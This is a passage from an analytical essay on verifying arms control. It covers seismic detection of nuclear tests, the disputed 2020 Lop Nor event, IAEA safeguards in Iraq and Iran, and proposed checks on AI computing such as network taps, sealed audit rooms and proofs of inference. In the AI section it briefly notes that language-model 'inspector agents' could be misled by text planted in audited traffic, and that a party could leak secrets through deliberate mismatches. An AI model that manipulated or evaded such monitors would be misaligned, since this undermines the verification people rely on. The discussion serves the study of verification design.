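| mb against Ms | The inequality above | The 0.64 line and σ |
| P against S waves | Ratio of wave heights | Regional absorption |
| Source motion | Records that the proposed motion would produce | Detailed model of the rock |
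| Yield | The formula above | Its two constants and any cavity factor |

Before a dispute arises, two rival states could agree on every entry in the last column and check their choices against announced nuclear tests and well-studied earthquakes. Both would then get the same numbers from the same recordings. The numbers could still be wrong where neither state has good data, which is likely at a test site that foreigners cannot visit.

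An accuser's model could also try hundreds of frequency bands and time windows, then submit only the combination that makes the P waves look suspiciously strong. Every figure in its certificate would still be correct. To prevent this, the specification should fix the bands and windows in advance and require results from every station within a stated distance, including those that recorded nothing.

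Another weakness of reconstructing the source is that an earthquake might fit the recordings as well as the proposed explosion does. The program can quickly confirm that the explosion fits, but to rule out an earthquake it would have to repeat the whole search through millions of motions, and the certificate would then save no work.

Matching an event to a template is easier to check. Two events at nearly the same place produce similar signals at the same station, so software can search for faint signals that resemble an earlier recording. Kitov estimates that this lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten. Using 76 earlier events as templates, he searched three days of June 2020 data from the region around Lop Nor and found 30 events, only one of which was in the official bulletin. Most took place during working hours, which suggests mining. No analyst had reviewed them, but anyone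 with the recordings could recompute each match.

Machine learning can also classify events directly. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that separate earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise, using about 200,000 recordings from more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The classifiers were tested on 10,000 events from the regional network and on blasts and surface events unlike those in the training data. The second set of tests is more useful for arms control, because a classifier used to verify a treaty would have to work in unfamiliar regions and recognise a kind of explosion that nobody has openly set off there for decades.

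*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) includes nuclear explosions among its seven classes, but it separates "felt" earthquakes from "damaging" and "generic" ones. Whether people feel an earthquake depends partly on where they live, so a classifier could do well on these classes by learning how cataloguers label events.

Even a very good classifier would produce many false alarms, because tests are rare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 35,000 events in a year's bulletin, it would produce about 350 false alarms, almost one a day. The classifier could still help analysts decide which events to examine first.

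### The Kara Sea in 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. American officials had seen activity at the site and suspected a nuclear test. Better analysis of the recordings placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site. Seismologists also found a smaller event at nearly the same place a few hours later, as one would expect after an earthquake. A panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the first event was not nuclear.

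The evidence that settled this case consisted of arrival times and a second set of similar waves, so a program could have checked it. Activity at the test site had made the first interpretation more convincing than the seismic data justified.

### Lop Nor in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the seismic event's magnitude as 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion.

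The test ban organisation first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it added that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the organisation could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the events earlier.

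The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR examined the recordings independently. It found P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, which would fit an explosion, but it had good data from only one station, in Kazakhstan. Natural earthquakes can look the same under those conditions. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando of NORSAR says the evidence is not conclusive either way.

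NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, and the formula above gives 5.4 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, within that range. Both estimates assume the explosion was in solid rock. If a cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 70, an estimate of 15 tonnes would correspond to a true yield of about 1,050 tonnes. Without a cavity, a 3-tonne explosion could have been an ordinary chemical blast. The right factor is also uncertain. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the salt lake there suitable for decoupling, whereas Liang notes that China's earlier tests took place in granite and other rock.

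SWP considers the two signals suspicious because a cavity might have collapsed shortly after an explosion. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, but the organisation's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart. According to Osugi, they are also more than 100 km from the test site, although SWP places the event directly beneath it. With so few recordings, the coordinates could be badly wrong, so they don't refute the explanation, but they don't support it either.

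Other evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the event, and saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site. Nobody has announced finding radioactive material from a test. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), points out that nothing published about the signal is unique to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site. The United States may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say.

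The organisation's rule would put an event of magnitude 2.75 in the "not considered" category. A more sensitive program could confirm the arrival times and the ratio of P to S waves in the Kazakh recording, but hardly anyone disputes those measurements, and the program could not confirm the cause. A larger event is easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site, as strong as a 3-kiloton explosion in solid rock. Its waves resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past Chinese tests.

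### Who decides what an event was

Under the treaty, the organisation supplies data and screening results, but each member state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This would remain true even if all the members' checkers gave the same numbers. Osugi notes that the treaty also contains no procedure for calculating a yield.

A state that suspected a nuclear test could ask for an explanation, directly or through the organisation, but it would not have to do so before requesting an on-site inspection. The organisation's Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. A certificate could give all 51 members the same recomputed figures, but they would remain free to vote as they chose, and some would probably follow their allies.

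The inspection area may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and be at most 50 km across, so a single inspection could not include both of the locations the organisation gave for June 2020. Inspectors could search for cavities by measuring gravity, electrical resistance and the way artificial vibrations pass through the ground. They could also look for radioactive gases, but the most useful ones decay within weeks or months and would have been gone long before the American accusation. The organisation planned to test some of the instruments in Namibia in 2026.

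The treaty sets no annual quota of inspections like the three or seven discussed in the 1963 talks. As Daley explains, seismologists in 1963 could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and they still can't. The screening rule left about 5,000 events unresolved in 2024, so seven inspections could have covered roughly one in 700. Better methods for telling tests from earthquakes would make a small number of inspections more useful.

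None of these inspection powers is available yet. The treaty has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

China could offer evidence without waiting for the treaty. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from closer stations that could settle the matter. If China released them now, the United States could suspect that someone had altered them in the past six years. If China had published a hash of the recordings in June 2020, the United States could check that they hadn't changed since then.

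## Checkable claims about AI computing

Training an AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces no seismic signal, and from outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Satellites can locate the building and its power lines but can't detect what it computes. No arms control treaty limits AI development yet, but much of the recent design work on certificates concerns how rivals could verify compliance with one.

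Daley's example is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers stricter rules, under which states might have to register every model, run only models on an approved list, and prevent forbidden uses of those models, such as fraud or help with weapons.

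### What a state would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

| Claim | What a program could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The state has declared all its large data centres | Whether each chip's record runs unbroken from the factory | Chips that nobody recorded |
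| A known data centre did only declared work | Whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time and power | Jobs smaller than the measurement error |
| The declared work happened as described | A proof or sealed record of the computation | False entries that nobody sampled |
| The declared work obeyed the rules | Whether the model is on the approved list | Forbidden uses of an approved model |

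Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them. A register could track each one from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors could visit a random sample. Chips sold before the register existed would be harder to trace.

Accounting for what the chips did is more like accounting for the nuclear material in a reprocessing plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the inspecting state can estimate that total only to within 5%, the error could be as large as 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide an undeclared run above the limit. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total from sensors, such as power meters, and look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously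 slowly or used too much electricity. They expect these methods to suit only agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

Cankaya describes another check, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. Reading a piece from the machine's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server adds one or two microseconds. A late answer therefore suggests that something else is occupying the memory. Wiping machines this way between declared jobs would make a hidden training run lose its progress, unless the host could save a copy elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this timing check works across a data centre's network.

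### A sealed room inside the data centre

Cankaya published the working draft through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2026, partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. The system it proposes would fit existing data centres, and neither state would have to trust a chip that the other had supplied. It follows a user's request to a model like this:

1. The request and the model's answer pass through a network tap, a simple device that the inspecting state relies on. The tap cuts all the traffic into chunks and hashes each one without interpreting it.
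2. The hashes leave through the host's gateway, which turns the light signal into electricity and back to remove anything hidden in the light. Glass splitters give both states a copy of what was sent. The host recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else, and the inspecting state makes sure that the gateway changed nothing.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
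4. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room at the host's site. The host has to supply the matching traffic, the model and its settings.
5. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They rerun the computation to see whether it gives the same answer, and then apply the treaty's rules.
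6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. When there is no problem, it need only list the hashes that they checked.

If the host can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two states have to investigate. If the three computers' outputs differ, only that fact leaves the room. Even so, the inspecting state could program its computer to produce a mismatch on purpose, leaking one bit of secret information. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many such mismatches to tolerate.

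The design assumes that the host can communicate with the servers only through the tap, but a host might try to use radio waves or the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a kilobit a second is more realistic than eliminating them. The sealed room needs much stricter protection because it contains both the host's model and computers that the host doesn't trust, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

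The tap works better in a data centre that answers requests than in one that trains models, because a few hundred chips can answer requests as a self-contained group with a single tapped link to the outside. Training may need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links between its chips.

### Where the simple checker stops

Small, fixed programs can compare hashes and check that a model is on the approved list. Both states can examine the glass splitters under a microscope. Rerunning the model takes powerful chips that may be untrustworthy, so a small trusted computer gives them the inputs, withholds the answer the host claimed, and compares that answer with the chips' output itself.

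Deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a fraud requires judgment. Cankaya would give this job to "inspector agents", language models that read the sampled traffic and return a verdict. In one such system, Agentic Witnessing, the agent can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits how much the agent can leak, but its answer can still be wrong, and the traffic could contain text written to manipulate it.

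Having three computers doesn't solve this. If each party runs its own agent, the agents will probably disagree about borderline cases, and the system releases a verdict only when they agree. If all three run the same agent, they can agree every time, but both states then have to trust a large model that neither can fully examine, which the rest of the system was meant to avoid.

Errors by the agent also weaken the sampling. If every check is reliable, 3,000 samples with no violations show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all requests are violations, however large the data centre is. If the agent notices only half of the violations, that limit rises to 0.2%. If it wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, the two states will have about three false alarms to investigate for every 3,000 samples.

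In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1% of them is 17 million. Sampling can therefore expose routine violations, but it would almost certainly miss a single request for help with a weapon.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they took little enough computation. The host could then prove that a particular model had produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The zkLLM system can already do this for fairly small language models. For one with 13 billion weights, a proof took 803 seconds on a single chip. At that speed, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, they would rule out false claims about more than 0.028% of the fleet's requests, but up to 4.8 million false claims a day could still go undetected. Cankaya estimates that each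 proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, but this estimate extrapolates from much smaller models.

These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round off decimals as they go. The proved calculation can therefore differ slightly from the one the chips did. Reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to verify inference (running a trained model) that saves most of the work by checking only a small part of the computation. The host seals the model's weights in a Merkle tree beforehand. For each answer, it also seals the trace, the list of all the values the model computed to produce that answer.

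The checker picks one output value at random and requires the host to open it, along with the values and weights that produced it. If the inputs were 3 and 4 and their weights were 2 and −1, the result should be 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the checker rejects a trace that gives 5. (Real models also apply a fixed function to the sum, which here would leave 2 unchanged.) The checker then picks one of the inputs at random, checks how the model computed it, and repeats this step until it reaches the user's question.

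The measurements below are for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that is small and old by 2026 standards. zkLLM's developers reported its proof size.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proof | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to seal the trace, plus 0.007 for each opening |
| Proof size | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Checking the proof | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
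| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Part of the computation covered | All of it | One path |

Sealing the trace is about 67,000 times faster than making the full proof but gives a much weaker guarantee. That guarantee applies when a host runs a clearly different model and seals that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues could tell Llama-2-7B from its chat version on every path they tested. They also tried to forge traces, and none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. A more skilful forger might still succeed, and the researchers leave security against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem.

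One path has at most a one-in-4,096 chance of finding a single false value in a layer of 4,096 values. To raise the chance to 90%, the checker would need at least 9,400 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each and with no overlapping openings, those paths would total about 32 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model.

Each audit also reveals some of the model's real weights, so thousands of audits could give a rival a large part of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less work than proving the whole computation. As it stands, the method would suit a company checking that its supplier hasn't switched to a cheaper model. A rival government would have far more reason to forge a trace and more resources to do it.

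### How soon any of this could work

Baker and colleagues outline six mostly independent ways to check an AI agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that states could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three, which rely on people, could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

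Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a broadly similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025. They judge that rules on data centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, though they say the cost and difficulty are uncertain. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years.

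The two groups differ more over the security features that some AI chips already have. Harack and colleagues think these features, combined with a neutral data centre that both states build and guard, could allow a quick start. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions, and calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya does not rely on these features, and prefers to keep the sealed room at the host's site so that secret data never has to leave. But that design also needs parts that nobody has built, including a fixed-circuit device to strip hidden signals from network traffic.

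### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley objects that solving these problems one at a time may not bring an agreement closer, because improving one part of verification can make another worse. When the inspecting state gets better at analysing records, the host hands over fewer of them for fear of what else they reveal. This leaves the inspecting state less certain, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

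Cankaya's system limits what the host reveals, since the host keeps the traffic and releases only hashes and short verdicts. But if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is. A rival could combine this with satellite images and hiring records to work out when a laboratory is preparing a new model. The host could send dummy traffic to hide the pattern, but the inspecting state would have to check that it was only dummy traffic.

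Daley wants designers to measure what each system reveals beyond the answer to the treaty question, including after repeated queries. Daley also wants them to give the host evidence of how the other side handled the host's information. These measures would slow the cycle but not end it.

A limit on training may also become outdated. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and some models improve when they spend longer on each answer, without any new training. By the time an audit finds a forbidden run, the host may already have finished the model and copied it. Cankaya's system can re-examine old records with better software, which helps establish what happened but gives no advance warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training and penalties agreed beforehand.

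He also points out that seismologists from rival states spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring network. He doesn't think AI verification can wait that long. He proposes short rounds of joint or parallel tests, starting before any treaty talks, to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

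## Why the absence of hidden activity resists proof

Inspectors can audit AI computing only in the data centres they know about. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative as one of the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements, and nuclear inspectors have struggled with it for decades.

Inspectors can check each entry in a declaration, but to prove it complete they would have to rule out hidden activity in every building and tunnel in the country, by every method of making bomb material.

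No calculation on the records can show that nothing is missing from them, and neither can a record of a search. If inspectors examined 10,000 buildings and found nothing, a hidden plant could still be in another building or under a hill. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, and a plant of 2,000 square metres would take up roughly one part in 800 million of that.

The claim that a hidden plant exists has a very short certificate, the plant's coordinates. Anyone who gets access can go there and look.

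### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the declared uranium was in place. But Iraq was secretly working on a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at sites the inspectors had never heard of.

Inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers and an Iraqi defector described what to look for. Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Intelligence agencies considered the method obsolete and paid it little attention, so they missed both the sites and the technique.

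The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's ordinary safeguards agreement. The ordinary agreement concentrates on nuclear material and the places that hold it. A state that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take samples. The ordinary agreement already let them request a special inspection of a suspect site, but Baker notes that visits under the protocol are politically much easier to request and so happen far more often. According to the IAEA, 138 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, in June 2025.

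### What supports a broader conclusion

If a state has accepted both agreements, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes how staff compare the state's reports with inspection results and other information, including open sources and tips from third parties. They look for signs that someone has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hidden anything elsewhere, and they must address every discrepancy. The agency can draw the conclusion once it has found nothing that "in its judgement" would cause concern.

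A program could do part of this work by confirming that every report arrived, that inspectors got into every place they asked to see, and that each discrepancy has a signed explanation. Deciding what counts as a sign of hidden activity is harder. In 2002 American officials argued that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges, while other experts thought they were for artillery rockets. A program could have confirmed the order and the dimensions of the tubes, but that would not have settled what they were for.

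For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. For states without the protocol (45 in 2023), the agency concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It has also decided to stop drawing conclusions for states whose old agreements excuse them from providing even an initial list of their material.

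A state can lose the broader conclusion. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) says the agency could no longer draw it for one state, which the summary does not name. In 2025 the agency again could not draw it for Ukraine, because circumstances outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, though they had found nothing suspicious. A treaty that punished every missing conclusion would therefore punish some honest states.

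A mistaken broader conclusion can also make later mistakes more likely, because inspectors can visit the state's declared sites less often once the agency has drawn it.

### South Africa's bombs and Iraq's missing records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material that year but admitted to the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to judge whether it had kept any material back.

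Inspectors can check for a hidden stock by comparing the bomb material with the waste from making it. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, and enrichment splits it into a small part with a higher percentage and a large part, the waste, with a lower one. If the waste contains 0.3%, making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium leaves about 217 kg of waste, so a hidden stock of bomb material should correspond to a surplus of waste. But in 300 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content amounts to 30 kg of uranium-235, which is more than one significant quantity.

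South Africa opened its old operating records and let inspectors visit places it had not declared. The IAEA found the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have produced, and South Africa was among the 74 states that received the broader conclusion for 2023. The case is encouraging, but it depended on a government that wanted inspectors to succeed.

In 2002, Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, because it had done so secretly and without keeping adequate records. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to about 12,000 pages but still left gaps, which the American government treated as evidence of hidden weapons.

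Specific accusations were easier to test. The IAEA established that documents supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 its head told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began two weeks later. American-led investigators afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The governments that rejected the inspectors' findings in 2003 had therefore been too suspicious, although inspectors had been too trusting in 1990.

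### Iran after the strikes

The IAEA has a quite precise figure for the uranium enriched up to 60% that Iran held on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report, puts the stock at 440.9 kg. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest partly from operating records. At 60%, the whole stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

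The agency can't say how much of it remains or where it is. Inspectors left Iran that month, and an agreement in September to resume inspections lasted only until November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran let inspectors into its Bushehr power plant in early June 2026, but as of 13 November it had not let them return to any of the bombed nuclear facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

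Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". After measuring a container, they seal it and often point a camera at it so that they don't have to measure it again on every visit. The measurement stays useful only while the seal and the camera record are intact. The agency normally aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months.

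The agency used satellite images to identify damaged buildings, and by February 2026 it had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been removing uranium or clearing rubble. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied the same day that the site had suffered illegal attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, criticises the agency for publishing too little of what it observes at the damaged sites. Fuller reports would help outsiders, but photographs of the entrance would still not show what was in the tunnels.

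Iran's newest enrichment plant is on its list of declared facilities, yet the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, also at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began. A program that only counted entries would accept this one, so the specification should require a location that inspectors have confirmed.

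It should also set the date by which a plant must be on the list. Under the agency's current rule, a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule normally allowed the state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021, although the agency considers it binding. An undeclared plant under construction could therefore violate the current rule but not yet be due for declaration under the older one.

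The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium, but in January 2026 it warned that without reports and access it could not rule out diversion, just as a program returns no verdict when entries are missing. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and the agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies it again.

If inspectors return, they will first check whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said after an interim peace accord in June (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If they find 380 kg, the missing 60.9 kg would contain up to 36.5 kg of uranium-235, about one and a half significant quantities. Bombs might have burst some of the containers, or somebody might have removed them before the bombing. Inspectors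 couldn't tell which happened from the arithmetic, but they might be able to from residue in the tunnels.

Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran may have other motives, but the fear is reasonable, since the location of the Isfahan plant would help both inspectors and an air force. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between monitoring and security.

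Such gaps can last a long time. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and for years the IAEA could say only that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. The agency reported the Syrian questions resolved in 2026, with help from a new government, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی*.

### Making hidden activity harder to hide

Treaties can reduce what inspectors have to search for. If the rules confine centrifuges to listed sites, a single centrifuge anywhere else is a violation, and nobody has to prove what it was for. The escrow designed for North Korea also requires an entry for every point on a map, though someone still has to visit points that are marked empty but look suspicious.

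Inspectors can also track things that a hidden plant would need. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency monitored Iran's uranium mills and its production of centrifuge rotors. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have needed secret sources of uranium and rotors. Iran ended the agency's access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has. Restoring the cameras would not show what the workshops made in the years without monitoring.

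Environmental sampling can expose work that records leave out. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The age of plutonium is especially revealing. Plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241, which chemists remove when they separate plutonium from used fuel. The americium then builds up again, so the age in years is

t = (14.35 / ln 2) × ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241).

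If a sample contains one atom of americium-241 for every ten of plutonium-241, the plutonium was separated about two years earlier. This estimate ignores the decay of americium, which is much slower. A program can redo the calculation, if both sides trust the sample and the laboratory. North Korea told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but samples indicated several occasions. A clean swipe cloth is much weaker evidence that no separation took place, because the host may have scrubbed the room or the inspectors may have visited the wrong building.

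To follow up a suspicion, inspectors need the right to visit places the host did not list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Inspections are much harder to start under the test ban treaty, which requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to vote in favour. But no state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

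People who work on a secret programme may be the best source of evidence about it. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's nuclear centre in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison for it. A treaty could offer informants asylum and require states to let citizens report violations, although a government prepared to hide a bomb programme might ignore that requirement.

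Inspectors don't have to trust an informant whose tip gives a location, because they can go there and judge what they find, as they did in Iraq. A vague warning that something is hidden gives them nothing to check. Protecting the informant's identity makes a tip harder for other governments to assess, so a tip should lead to an inspection rather than serve as the basis for a verdict.

### How much a clean search is worth

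Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials argued that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It is some evidence, though, if the search would probably have found something. Let p be the chance of a hidden programme before the search and m the chance that the search would miss it. If inspectors find nothing, and searches never raise false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the new chance as

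pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10% and a yearly search would find a programme with probability 0.7, so m is 0.3. One clean search lowers the chance of a hidden programme to 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%. After three independent clean searches, m is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance is 0.0027/0.9027, or about 0.3%.

Now suppose the three searches share a blind spot. For example, they all use satellite images, and anything that hides a plant from the first search also hides it from the others. The second and third searches then add nothing, and the chance stays at 3.2%.

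| Chance before searching | After three independent searches | After three with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 23% |

Two governments can agree on everything the inspectors did and reach very different conclusions. Suppose one initially puts the chance of hidden activity at 10% and trusts the searches, so it lowers its estimate to 0.3%. The other starts at 50% and suspects the searches have a blind spot, so its estimate falls only to 23%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. A treaty could specify a starting figure, but a government would be unlikely to decide whether to go to war based on a number its negotiators had accepted years earlier.

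The 0.7 is also an estimate, because nobody has a list of hidden programmes from which to calculate how many a search would miss. In a plutonium store, by contrast, inspectors can calculate the chance of detecting a theft of a given size from the number of containers they open.

Repeating the same search can lower the probability of a hidden programme only so far. If one possible programme in ten would escape every available method, no number of clean searches can lower a 10% starting probability below 1.1%. A state could also start a programme after the last search. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, even independent yearly searches leave about a 0.4% chance of a hidden programme, and each year without a search adds roughly one percentage point. It therefore makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons, as Harack and colleagues recommend for AI agreements. A tunnel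 hides centrifuges from a satellite, but it doesn't hide the purchase of their parts or stop an engineer from talking.

### What an AI search can add

AI can search far more images, customs records and company registers than human analysts could. A model might flag a dairy equipment firm that has bought vacuum pumps and high-strength steel but no milk tanks, and whose new building has an unusually large power supply. It could then output the coordinates and the relevant records, which inspectors could check without trusting the model. Checking 100 such leads could be worthwhile even if 99 turned out to be harmless.

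The IAEA (2025) told the United Nations in October 2025 that it was developing AI applications for safeguards. Performance on known sites is a poor guide to how well such tools would find unknown ones. The Euratom tool that reduced 700 events to 11 works on footage from known installations. Only a handful of secret nuclear plants have ever come to light, so there are few examples for training a model and even fewer for testing it. Better analysis also would not reveal what a satellite image does not capture. In the 2026 images of Isfahan, a model could have counted every vehicle at the tunnel entrance, but not the containers inside.

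A model's report that it found nothing contains no evidence that a checker could use to confirm that nothing is hidden. The inspecting state could attach a record of the search. A checker could then confirm that the images came from the satellite company, that they covered the whole country, and that the agreed model processed all of them and flagged none. This would show that the search took place, but not that the model could have distinguished a hidden plant from a warehouse.

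States could run trials to estimate the chance of detection. One team would hide records of a mock plant's purchases and construction in real data, and the other side's model would look for them. The estimate would be better than a guess, but a real host could study the trials and choose a different disguise. If it obtained a copy of the model, it could keep adjusting the disguise until the model flagged nothing.

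Suppose the initial probability that a hidden programme exists is 10%, and AI raises the chance that a search would find it from 0.7 to 0.9. If repeated searches all share the same blind spot, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%, compared with 3.2% without AI. This helps, but three independent searches with the older method would lower it further if they also found nothing. Running ten models on the same images would not make their searches independent if none of the images showed what was under a building's roof.

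An inspecting state's model could also flag suspicious locations with almost no effort, including military bases that its air force wants information about. The treaty could give each side a fixed number of challenge inspections a year, to use anywhere. Each visit to an innocent site would then leave one fewer for the other suspected sites, which should discourage careless accusations but would not stop a state from using a visit to spy.

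## What must still be trusted after the check

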